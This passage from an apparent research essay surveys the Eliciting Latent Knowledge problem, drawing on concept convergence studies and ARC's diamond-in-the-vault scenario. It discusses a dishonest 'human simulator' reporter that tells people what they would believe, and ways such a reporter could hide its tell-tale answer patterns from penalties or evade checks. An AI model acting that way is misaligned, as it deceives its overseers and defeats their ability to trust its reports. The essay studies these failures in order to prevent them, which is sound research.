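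Another philosopher has pointed out that this use of magnetism favors some moral theories before anyone has argued about ethics. If a word refers to the simplest property that fits well enough, simple theories such as utilitarianism and contractualism have an advantage over theories with many independent principles. Translating "morally wrong" by this criterion would give a machine the same bias. Realists might accept the bias as a consequence of their theory, but a developer who used the criterion would be settling a moral question by preferring short definitions.

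Dunaway and McPherson also offer an alternative for readers wary of the metaphysics. It uses similar ideas to explain why moral words *seem* to keep their referents, without concluding that they do.

Natural latents give a different result. If two large groups from the same society judge many actions, what their judgments share is roughly what people in that society condemn. This may be very nearly a natural latent, and it is useful for predicting the society. But a reporter that used it for "morally wrong" could never reveal a mistake that everyone shared. In a society that accepted slavery, the reporter would answer that slavery was not wrong. If a suitable moral property exists, Lewis's criterion might correct that mistake by overriding people's judgments. The two criteria therefore conflict more sharply over moral words than over charge or temperature.

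An AI might also represent something closer to people's values than their current verdicts are. A commenter on Wentworth's post expects a good predictor to represent human values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Less confidently, the commenter also expects it to represent what people would come to value after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict students' mistakes, and knowing what someone is trying to work out may similarly help to predict what they say while working it out.

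Someone replied that what people pursue is very different from the values they proclaim, and that neither is coherent. The commenter answered that both could help an AI make predictions. If so, the AI would contain several good candidates for "human values", and their predictive usefulness would not show which one people meant.

"Honest" also mixes description with approval. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* asked whether someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. Most people would say no, because they don't think of a trap as communication with ants, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think of people in the same way. Another reader argued that "dishonest" implies a behavior is bad, so an ambush in a war, which is sometimes good, is at most a borderline case. A quantity that described only the behavior would miss the approval or disapproval in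 the word's meaning.

### When a new case calls for a value judgment

The difficulty may extend well beyond moral words. A response to ARC's problem, which tried to work out what automatic translation would imply, argues that people refine even purely factual concepts according to their goals. Its example is a paragliding event whose organizers separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. No fact about licenses determined how to classify this pilot, so the organizers chose, from several reasonable ways of extending "licensed", one that suited their purposes.

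This counts against using reference magnets to settle what moral words refer to, because looking for the most natural extension of "wrong" assumes that there is a right extension to find. A moral realist can reply that choosing an extension and discovering one sometimes feel the same, as they may have to chemists studying jade.

A harder example is a plan for surgery that would replace a pet dog's body with its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would change nothing its owner cares about. Moving or turning the dog would also be harmless, so a reporter can't just refuse to answer about every geometric change. It seems to need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to tell which changes matter.

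Naturalness could easily give the wrong answer here. A definition of a healthy dog that mentioned only the distances between its parts would also cover the mirrored dog, and would need an extra clause to exclude that dog. Natural latents don't help much either, because they depend on probabilities for ordinary dogs, and in ordinary dogs healthy organs and the ability to eat go together.

Some readers thought the argument required too much of a translation. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" where people's concepts don't settle the question, and there may be many cases in which the answer is completely clear even though people can't check it. The response was meant to cover only questions with objective answers, so one reader thought it should have excluded the doubtful cases from the start. The reply was that a reporter has to know when to stop extending a concept, which also takes knowledge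 of people's values.

The warning proposed for jade is one way to stop without knowing people's values in advance, but the reporter would still need some idea of which refinements people would make. It would notice that "healthy" could come to require the ability to eat ordinary food, see that its answer depended on this, and warn the owner. But "healthy" could also come to require facing north, and without some idea of which refinements are likely, the reporter would have to warn the owner whenever a plan turned the dog around.

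## Whether separate learners converge enough to fix a translation

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners come to use about the same concepts. If so, networks trained separately should be similar inside, which researchers can check. They might be so similar that there is only one good way to match them, and the same might hold between a machine and a person.

Researchers use "convergence" for several kinds of resemblance. Two networks can have similar geometry, meaning they treat the same things as alike. They can contain the same individual features, such as one that responds to percent signs. Or it may be possible to work out a translation between them without any examples of what corresponds to what. Similar geometry and shared features can be compatible with many rival translations. Finding a correct translation without examples is better evidence against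 the rivals, because only the structure of the two systems could have picked it out.

### Similar geometry

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which acts as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Inputs that the network treats as alike get nearby points. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their embeddings converge toward a shared model of reality, whether the data is text, images or something else.

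Huh and his co-authors tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. Chance gives an overlap of about 1 percent. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the measurement with one common pair of models in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and got 13.5 percent. The main evidence in Huh's 2024 paper was that the overlap grew as language models became more capable.

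*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that other measures, which compare the whole layout of two spaces, rise with a network's size even when the two networks have nothing in common. Longer embeddings produce more chance correlations, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, of which researchers usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, so that they no longer matched their images, and repeating the whole procedure each time. A score counts only if it exceeds the scores from about 95 percent of the shuffles. If the real pairs score 0.50 and this threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

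After this correction, most of the evidence for a shared overall layout disappeared. The correlation between a language model's ability and its score on one measure of overall layout fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbor lists stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are.

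Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even about nearest neighbors. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a photo of a car may be a fairly different vehicle, because the collection holds nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbors in collections of a million or more. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, the same share as ten out of 1,024. So the agreement in the earlier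 tests is mostly about broad categories.

Poor captions only partly explained the weak match between vision and language models. Captions of up to 500 words improved it, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. With these captions, vision and language models agreed on the overall ordering of similarities only 51 to 58 percent as well as vision models agreed with each other. For the ordering within a single category, the figure was 77 to 85 percent, so the division between shared categories and unshared detail is slightly less neat than Koepke and colleagues describe.

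Researchers disagree about whether better models will close the gap. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, recent language models did not continue the 2024 trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that vision and language models still agree much less than models of the same kind agree with each other. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues found that no linear map aligns current vision and language embeddings. They trace this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

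These results make the conclusion of *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) look too strong. Ramidi and Scharp reviewed earlier studies and concluded that embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying geometry, and that simple linear maps can bring them into close correspondence. The later measurements mostly agree for broad categories, but a translation that gets those right can distinguish a diamond from a cat and still confuse a diamond with a good fake.

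### When theory predicts agreement

Two recent theorems describe conditions under which separate learners should agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to predict the embedding of one view of something from the embedding of another. The paper proves that two such networks, one trained on images and the other on text, learn the same embedding up to a rotation if both kinds of data depict the same world and the paired views in each relate the same states of that world. Models that learn by predicting the next word don't meet this condition, which may explain why they align with vision only partly. In the paper's experiments, a text network with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size.

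If the vault owner's concepts and the machine's variables differed only by a rotation of a 768-dimensional space, 768 suitable examples would determine the translation for every other case, including those nobody could label. This is because a rotation of that space is determined by what it does to 768 points, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

But the examples have to vary in every direction. Suppose some combination of the machine's variables changes only when someone tampers with the camera in a way no person understands, so it stays at zero in every case people can check. Even 768 easy cases would not determine how to translate that combination.

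A rotation also preserves only distances and angles, and it can mix axes such as speed and temperature. So even if two learners' representations match perfectly up to a rotation, we don't know which direction a word stands for until someone works out the rotation.

The theorem about Alice and Bob relies on both agents making exactly the same predictions. Cifuentes (2026) relaxes this assumption in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. He studies world models with a hidden state that changes with each action and observation. For ordinary models of this kind, he shows that even some simple patterns of behavior have implementations that no approximate mapping connects. But in linear models, the hidden state is a vector and the numbers need not be probabilities. If two linear models make nearly the same predictions and neither is larger than necessary, both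 map to a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in their predictions.

The result holds only when the difference is already small, and it covers only some kinds of behavior. It would explain convergence between neural networks only if they contain minimal linear models, which nobody has yet found inside a network. Experiments have found something similar in networks for a stricter class, in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state. Cifuentes proves a similar result for that class under extra conditions.

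### The same individual features

Interpretability researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often describe a direction, for example as "adverbs of frequency". Some researchers hoped that these directions were the true units of the network's computation. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same directions.

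Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on one layer of a small language model. They used the same data in the same order, and changed only the random numbers that set the starting weights. Each dictionary had about 33,000 features. Since the features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They did this twice, once for the weights that detect a feature and once for the weights that write it back. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

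Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, 30 percent were. Even when nine autoencoders were compared, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries lowered it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 percent of features in common.

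Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted quite accurately when it would be active. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who looked at only one dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the country-name feature depended on the random seed.

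In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75 percent figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

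The stable features, those that reappeared, also mattered more to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues did less damage by deleting unstable features than by deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling or punctuation. Together they covered nearly the same region of the space in each run, but different runs divided that region differently.

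Even a feature that always reappeared might not be a basic unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries ranging from 768 to about 98,000 features. They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, and some of these resembled several of its features at once.

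Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary can hold six features and use two of them for a blue square. It can also hold nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so a large dictionary tends to contain "blue square". Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers are unsure whether a correct set of basic units exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

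All of these autoencoders learned from the activations of a single network, so differences in data or experience can't explain their disagreement. The disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes to translate "diamond" by finding the machine's one feature for it. It matters less for translation in general, which needs only some function of the machine's variables. If every dictionary covers the same region, "diamond" could be a function of one feature in one dictionary and of four in another, and both functions could give the same answers.

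### Translation without paired examples

Structure alone can determine a translation. Suppose that in a language model the distance between "cat" and "dog" is 2, between "dog" and "airplane" 8, and between "cat" and "airplane" 9. In a vision model with three kinds of picture, the distance between A and B is 8, between B and C 2, and between A and C 9. Only one of the six ways to match the words with the pictures preserves all three distances, with A as the airplane, B as the dog and C as the cat. If "airplane" were equally far from "cat" and "dog" in both models, two matches would fit, and the distances could not be used to tell cats from dogs.

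People measure the distances in each system separately, and a rearrangement is acceptable only if it preserves them. This rules out Putnam's rearrangements, which rely on the freedom to reinterpret every word, including words for relations. The restriction is external to speakers' theory, in Chalmers's sense, but it assumes that both systems treat the same things as similar, which may be false.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried this with real models in *It's a (Blind) Match!*. For each of ten everyday categories, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of pictures and a language model's embeddings of phrases naming the category. They then looked for the matching, out of 3,628,800 possible ones, that best preserved the distances between categories. The best vision model got 80 percent of the categories right on one set of pictures and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent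 for random guessing.

In one comparison, methods that always found the best-fitting match got every category right, while methods that returned a match with a somewhat worse fit got only 18 to 38 percent right. The correct match did fit the distances best, but many wrong matches had a fairly close fit.

When Schnaus and colleagues tried larger problems, using subsets drawn from 100 categories, accuracy was high for some subsets with fewer than 40 categories but fell as they added more. They had also chosen subsets that the two models represented similarly, which required already knowing the correct match. Their method becomes impractical well before 100 categories, and they doubt that it could work for concepts such as "freedom of speech", which appear in text but hardly ever in pictures.

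Even the tests with ten categories relied on human labels to sort the pictures before averaging them. When a computer grouped the pictures by similarity instead, the best combination of models labeled 51 percent of them correctly. Schnaus and colleagues had also shown that the alignment between vision and language falls steadily as one shuffles the correct match, and they report the same for networks with random weights. Some of the structure that makes matching possible may therefore come from the pictures and sentences themselves, not from anything the networks learned.

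Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, had much more success between text models. They imagined an attacker who steals a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. The attacker has another embedding model and knows only that the hidden texts are, say, in English. They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, using different texts for each model, so the translator never saw two embeddings of the same text.

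The translator had to meet four requirements at once:

- A second network, which tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- An embedding that goes into the translator's shared space and back to its own model's space should come out nearly unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other model's space and back should come out nearly unchanged too.
- Embeddings that are similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

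To test the result, they translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the 8,191 others in the same batch. Three of their five main text models had started from the same pretrained network, and most of those were already compatible without translation. Pairs that had started from different networks are therefore the better test. For these pairs, the translator found the correct embedding for 82 to 100 percent of texts, while untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

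The translator, trained on passages related to Wikipedia, was less reliable on unfamiliar texts. For tweets, the pairs with different starting networks got 53 to 100 percent right, with most above 90. For medical records the range was 1 to 60 percent, and more than half of the pairs scored below 20 percent. Translation into the space of a model trained partly on images succeeded at most 35 percent of the time, and sometimes almost never. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 92 percent with a million embeddings from the first model, 81 percent with 50,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Accuracy fell to zero when they dropped the third or fourth requirement.

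This is the best evidence so far that separate learners can converge enough to fix a translation, but the models tested have much in common. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks that share an objective and a type of data. The results for medical records also matter to the vault's owner, because she needs a translation that holds in situations unlike the ones she can check, and this one failed most often on unfamiliar material.

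The test also measures whole texts rather than single concepts. In almost any text, things that look like diamonds are diamonds, so a translator that swapped "diamond" for "looks like a diamond" would still put nearly every embedding closest to its correct counterpart. A score of 99 percent wouldn't rule out that mistake.

### Agreement between machines and people

Because researchers can't directly read a person's concepts as numbers, they ask people which things are alike. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and co-authors that analyzed 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects, in which a person or an AI model picked the odd one out. From these choices, the researchers calculated a 66-dimensional space for people and another for each of two AI models, one that worked with text and one that worked with both text and images. Many of the dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as whether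 an object relates to animals. The models' spaces strongly resembled the human one. They also resembled patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

The resemblance is real, but the text model learned from an enormous amount of human writing and gave its answers as predicted text. A model would pick the same odd ones out as people if it represented animals much as they do, but also if its concepts were quite different and it had a good idea of what people say. The judgments can't distinguish these cases, just as labels from the vault's owner can't.

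Brain recordings avoid this problem because the comparison doesn't rely on the model's answers, but the agreement can be slight. Ramidi and Scharp cite a study in which people listened to stories while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers compared how similar words were to each other in the recordings with how similar they were in two language models. The average correlations were 0.086 and 0.057. Scalp recordings are noisy, so low correlations don't show that the concepts differ, but these are much too low to settle a translation.

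Another study in their review suggests that people and machines may need only a few shared words. The researchers simulated a child who already knows some words and must match two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with the familiar ones. The simulated child was right about 80 percent of the time with 21 known words and about 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But choosing between two matches is an easy test. An owner who has to choose among thousands of candidates for "diamond" would need far more information from the structure.

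### A shared world or shared data

The critic who questioned whether temperature is independent of the observer doesn't dispute that current networks converge, but she thinks their data explains it. People photograph things they find interesting, with cameras designed around human eyes, and write about the same things in human categories. A vision model and a language model that both learn about cars are therefore learning from two records of how people see and use cars. Datasets that look separate are often samples of the same internet. Networks also share some learning biases, such as a tendency toward simple solutions. On this view, a network trained only on protein-folding simulations might have no variable that corresponds to anything people have a word for.

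Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that recorded brain activity in people and macaques as they looked at the same 92 pictures of objects. Both species represented the objects in partly similar ways, though macaques haven't learned from internet text. But macaques have eyes and brains much like ours and live among objects of about the same size. Ramidi and Scharp similarly argue that the shared structure in all the evidence they review could come from the methods that produce embeddings, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, so they reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality.

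The cause of the match may not matter in practice. If AI systems share human concepts because they learn from human data, the owner of the vault can still use the match. The critic accepts this but points out that the match then depends on how people happen to train AI. It could weaken if that changes, for example if an AI learned mainly by trial and error from its own sensors.

Machine learners could also converge with one another but not with people. One commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky expects very powerful AIs to arrive at similar models of the world that all differ from ours. Such AIs would agree about which things belong together, but people would still use categories like "jade", which covers two different minerals.

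The theorems give some reason to expect this. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee holds between agents who make the same predictions. Two excellent predictors will both be close to the truth, and so to each other, while people's predictions may be far from both. Cifuentes's result also guarantees a close match only when predictions are close. As in the earlier example of the rings, such AIs might agree on two concepts where people have only one, "gold".

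Koepke and colleagues found a mild version of the same pattern. Language models agreed closely with other language models, and vision models with other vision models, but the two kinds agreed with each other only on broad categories. Convergence within a group seems to be weak evidence of convergence with anyone outside it, so comparing AI models only with each other can't establish that the concepts they share include human ones.

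The commenter accepts that such an AI could still predict people's judgments, but thinks people could give it a *goal* expressed in human concepts only if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, at least for that AI.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could vary the models' data and ability separately. One group of models would learn from human text and photographs, as now. Another would learn from sensors that record continuously at random places, so that no person chooses what to record. The places and sensors would vary between models, and some sensors would detect infrared light or ultrasound, since cameras and microphones are built around human senses. Researchers would then try to translate between models without paired examples, and between each model and a map of similarities based on people's judgments of the same scenes.

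The explanations predict different results for the models that learned from sensors:

| Explanation | Translation between two of these models | Translation between one of these models and people | Effect of greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure of the world produces shared concepts | Works | Works | Both translations improve |
| Shared human data produces them | Fails | Fails | Little change in either |
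| Strong AIs converge with one another but not with people | Works | Works at best for weaker models | The first improves while the second gets worse |

Given the studies above, researchers should repeat every test on untrained networks and on shuffled pairs to measure how much agreement arises without any learning. They should use large collections that contain many near-identical items, because small ones hide disagreement about detail. They should also compare people's judgments with the models' internal states rather than with the models' answers, since a model that had also learned to predict people would give human answers whatever concepts it used.

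The collections should also include things that look alike to people but give different sensor readings. Living leaves reflect much more near-infrared light than most artificial ones, so a model with a near-infrared sensor would easily distinguish a hedge from a plastic copy. If the translation without examples pairs people's concept "plant" with a variable that covers both, researchers can tell people which hedge is plastic and ask whether they still call it a plant.

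## Applying naturalness to the diamond in the vault

Even without such an experiment, the owner of the vault has to choose a reporter. She could use naturalness as a tie-breaker in four steps:

1. List the functions of the predictor's variables that match every answer people have given.
2. Score each function for naturalness.
3. Use the function with the best score.
4. If the best two scores are close, abstain, which means giving no answer in any case where those two functions disagree.

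Only functions that match every answer get onto the list, so she never has to weigh naturalness against fit.

Suppose "the diamond is in the vault" has three candidate translations. They agree in ordinary situations and differ when someone fakes the picture.

| What has happened | The diamond is there | The camera shows a diamond | A person would believe it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
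| A thief took the diamond and left the camera alone | No | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and hung up a photograph with visible edges | No | Yes | No |
| A thief took the diamond and faked the picture perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

People can judge every situation in the table except the perfect fake. People who notice the photograph's edges answer that the diamond is gone, which rules out "the camera shows a diamond". The direct translator ("the diamond is there") and the human simulator ("a person would believe it is there") still match every label. If nobody labeled a clumsy fake like this one, all three candidates would match.

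Requiring a candidate to match every human answer is risky, because one wrong label can rule out the right candidate. If people label 10,000 cases and have a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of mistaking a fake diamond for the real one, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63 percent. Such a mistake would rule out the direct translator and keep the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong only when people are sure that another answer is better, and training an AI to point out how people's judgments might be mistaken.

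### Definition length in physics

Lewis's criterion ranks the three candidates in the right order. A diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, so its definition in physical terms is fairly short. Defining "the camera shows a diamond" requires describing the camera and every picture that would count as showing a diamond. Defining "a person would believe it is there" requires describing a brain. If the definitions had lengths of 500, 20,000 and 1,000,000, the owner would choose the direct translator and have no reason to abstain.

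But other functions may be on the list. If every labeled theft left the pedestal empty, "something is on the pedestal" matches all the answers and has a shorter definition than "a diamond is on the pedestal". A glass copy could then fool the owner's reporter. She can prevent this by labeling some cases with glass copies, but she would also need cases with lumps of charcoal to rule out "some carbon is on the pedestal". Even "a diamond is on the pedestal" may not be what she means. A thief might leave a cheaper diamond in place of hers, and "the same diamond as yesterday" has a longer definition because it has to follow one object through time. Unless she labels a swap of this kind, Lewis's criterion favors "a diamond is on the pedestal", which misses the theft.

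A more basic difficulty is that Lewis's criterion ranks properties of the world, but the list contains functions of the machine's variables. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the owner can search its variables for the carbon lattice. Otherwise she has to know what each function tracks before she can score it, and knowing that would already give her the translation she was looking for.

Christiano and colleagues suggest an idea that is close to Lewis's theory and would avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose the predictor models the world as quarks. A person could specify that a diamond is some configuration of quarks, without knowing which, and that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A search would then look for a configuration that fits these facts. A few facts might be enough to find it, and everything else people know about diamonds could be used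 to check the result. The restriction to configurations of quarks plays the role of eligibility, and the facts play the role of fit. The restriction has to exclude the human simulator, though, since "whatever people would call a diamond" fits the same facts. Christiano and colleagues were not sure that a suitable restriction exists.

### Penalties on the reporter

The owner can measure how simple a function is inside the predictor without knowing what the function tracks. By this measure, "the camera shows a diamond" should be the simplest, because the picture is the predictor's own output. If clumsy fakes have ruled that function out, she has to compare the direct translator with the human simulator.

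Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training favor the direct translator. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which it would fail. They rejected a method if they found a single plausible failure.

The builder's simplest idea is to penalize complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The translator's advantage should be even larger if the reporter answers only one question, such as where the diamond is. The breaker replies that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, whereas the dictionary grows with the distance between the two models. The predictor might describe the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, and each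 step could make the dictionary longer.

To find the objects people recognize on a Game of Life grid, for example, the direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells. Suppose there are five objects. If each fits in a 3 by 3 square, the patterns take at most 45 bits to write down, but if each needs a 100 by 100 square, they may take 50,000. Suppose also that the rules people use to predict how the objects move take 5,000 bits in either case. The penalty then favors the direct translator for small objects and the human simulator for large ones, although the question and the right answer are the same.

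A penalty on computing time has a better chance of favoring the translator. The simulator must reason from the video to what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer may take a long time, and reasoning as a person would may be quick in the cases that come up in training. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but neither reporter could read such a message. For the penalty to work, the owner would need training cases that are hard for a reporter that only imitates people but easy for one that can look up what happened. Christiano and colleagues did not rule out that such cases exist.

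They also considered penalizing reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes at the end. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips some time after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will appear on camera. As *core assumptions of elk* points out, this penalty assumes that the predictor works things out in the order in which they happen.

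The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it will be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer "safe" before the honest reporter can answer.

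Another proposal was to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose a harmless-looking action is the first step in corrupting the camera's memory. When this action is taken, the predictor expects tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defense of the diamond in 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. People don't know what the action does and consider tampering and a successful defense equally unlikely. The human simulator would therefore report each in about 25 percent of cases and almost never report both, although the two would occur together in about 6 percent of cases if they were unrelated. The direct translator's answers don't show this odd pattern, so penalizing such patterns would favor it.

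A dishonest reporter could search for these patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need to know where human expectations are wrong, and it might learn this with little computation from a model slightly better than the human one and far smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was far from conclusive, and that some check of this sort might still give honesty a large advantage.

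ARC later offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. One entrant suggested penalizing abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. A thief might put up a screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The thefts are nearly identical, so the direct translator gives nearly identical answers, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" when the screen goes up too fast to see. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes its memory but greatly changes the situation that memory represents, so honest answers would also change abruptly.

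Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's state. But a dishonest reporter could encode useful information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Most of the counterexamples to the 2021 penalties rely on a predictor that is much larger than the human model. The penalties might therefore work well for a predictor whose variables are close to human concepts, but badly for the kind of system that originally worried Christiano and colleagues.

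### Why the right translation feels simple

Despite these failures, the right translation, which reports whether the diamond is *actually* there, seems easy to state. Leo Gao's *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why it can still be hard to find.

Gao's example is a tree. People use some mental procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A predictor of human behavior should learn this procedure, mistakes included, because it helps forecast what people do. People are also trying to refer to real trees, which might be defined as whatever they would call a tree after studying biology for long enough. This concept is much less useful for predicting how they will behave today, and Gao is not certain that it is well defined. A commenter thought that an AI rewarded for cutting down trees would have to learn which things really are trees. Gao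 replied that the person giving the rewards could still be fooled if the AI replaced the tree with a papier-mâché one.

Gao also discusses an argument by Collin Burns that the direct translator has a short specification. The specification would use a list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when Gao wrote, is true. A reporter that only repeated human opinion could not get them all right. If such a list would single out the direct translator, then "the reporter that gives these answers" fully describes it, even though nobody can write the list down. A thousand yes/no answers would add only 1,000 bits to the description, not counting the questions.

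Gao accepts that the translation may be simple in the sense that a short program could produce it, however long that program takes to run. But the short program would have to search for the translation. A neural network would have to contain the finished translation, which could be enormous, and training might never produce it if no training case required it. Gao compares this to asking a question of someone in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule in the vault. The person may fully understand that you want to know what is really there, but still has to work it out from the molecules.

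Much of Gao's remaining optimism comes from the possibility that some abstractions are universal, which would make "actually a tree" easy to work out from the predictor's own variables. Gao expects this to become less likely as systems become more capable.

### Cameras, scales and the natural latent

John Wentworth's *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* applies this hope to the vault, treating the frames of the video as the observations. The natural summary of the video contains whatever many frames have in common, including the look of the walls, the shape of the diamond, and any tiny flaw in the diamond that recurs across frames.

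A flaw in the diamond could reveal a fake. If the predictor models a flaw in the early frames as giving no information about the later ones, the "diamond" in the later frames comes from a different source. A screen showing an imperfect copy would therefore count as a separate abstraction, but a screen showing a perfect copy would not, because the frames would be the same.

Wentworth describes two other obstacles. First, a predictor that only has to forecast the video may never compute what happens behind the screen, so it might not contain the answer. If it has learned how objects move from one moment to the next, someone could perhaps use that knowledge to simulate what happens there. Second, the natural summary would mix the diamond with the walls and the lighting, and Wentworth had not yet worked out the mathematics for separating them.

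We can illustrate how much depends on the choice of observations with a calculation that does not come from any of these works. Suppose the diamond is gone in 10 percent of cases, and in half of these the thief fakes the picture well enough to convince everyone. People then believe whatever the picture shows, so "the camera shows a diamond" and "a person would believe it is there" get the same score.

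In every 100 cases, the camera shows a diamond in 95, but the diamond is gone in 5 of those 95. Someone who sees only the picture has on average 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, compared with 0.47 bits without the camera. Someone who knows only whether the diamond is there has on average 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the picture.

Now suppose the owner adds a scale under the diamond and a probe that touches it, and the thief can fake any camera but neither of these instruments. The table gives each candidate's total error as a natural latent, which is its mediation error plus its redundancy error for each observation. A lower total is better.

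| Observations | Error of "the diamond is there" (bits) | Error of "the camera shows a diamond" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 0.67 | 0 |
| One camera and the scale | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| One camera, the scale and the probe | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| The scale and the probe | 0 | 0.48 |

With two cameras, the picture is an exact natural latent and the diamond is not. With the scale and the probe, the diamond is and the picture is not, and a test of how the stone reflects light would widen the gap. Results are less stable when cameras are combined with other instruments. One camera and a scale favor the picture, adding the probe favors the diamond, and adding a second camera favors the picture again, by 0.48 to 0.67. The owner could therefore get either reporter by adding another instrument, without any change to the diamond or the thief.

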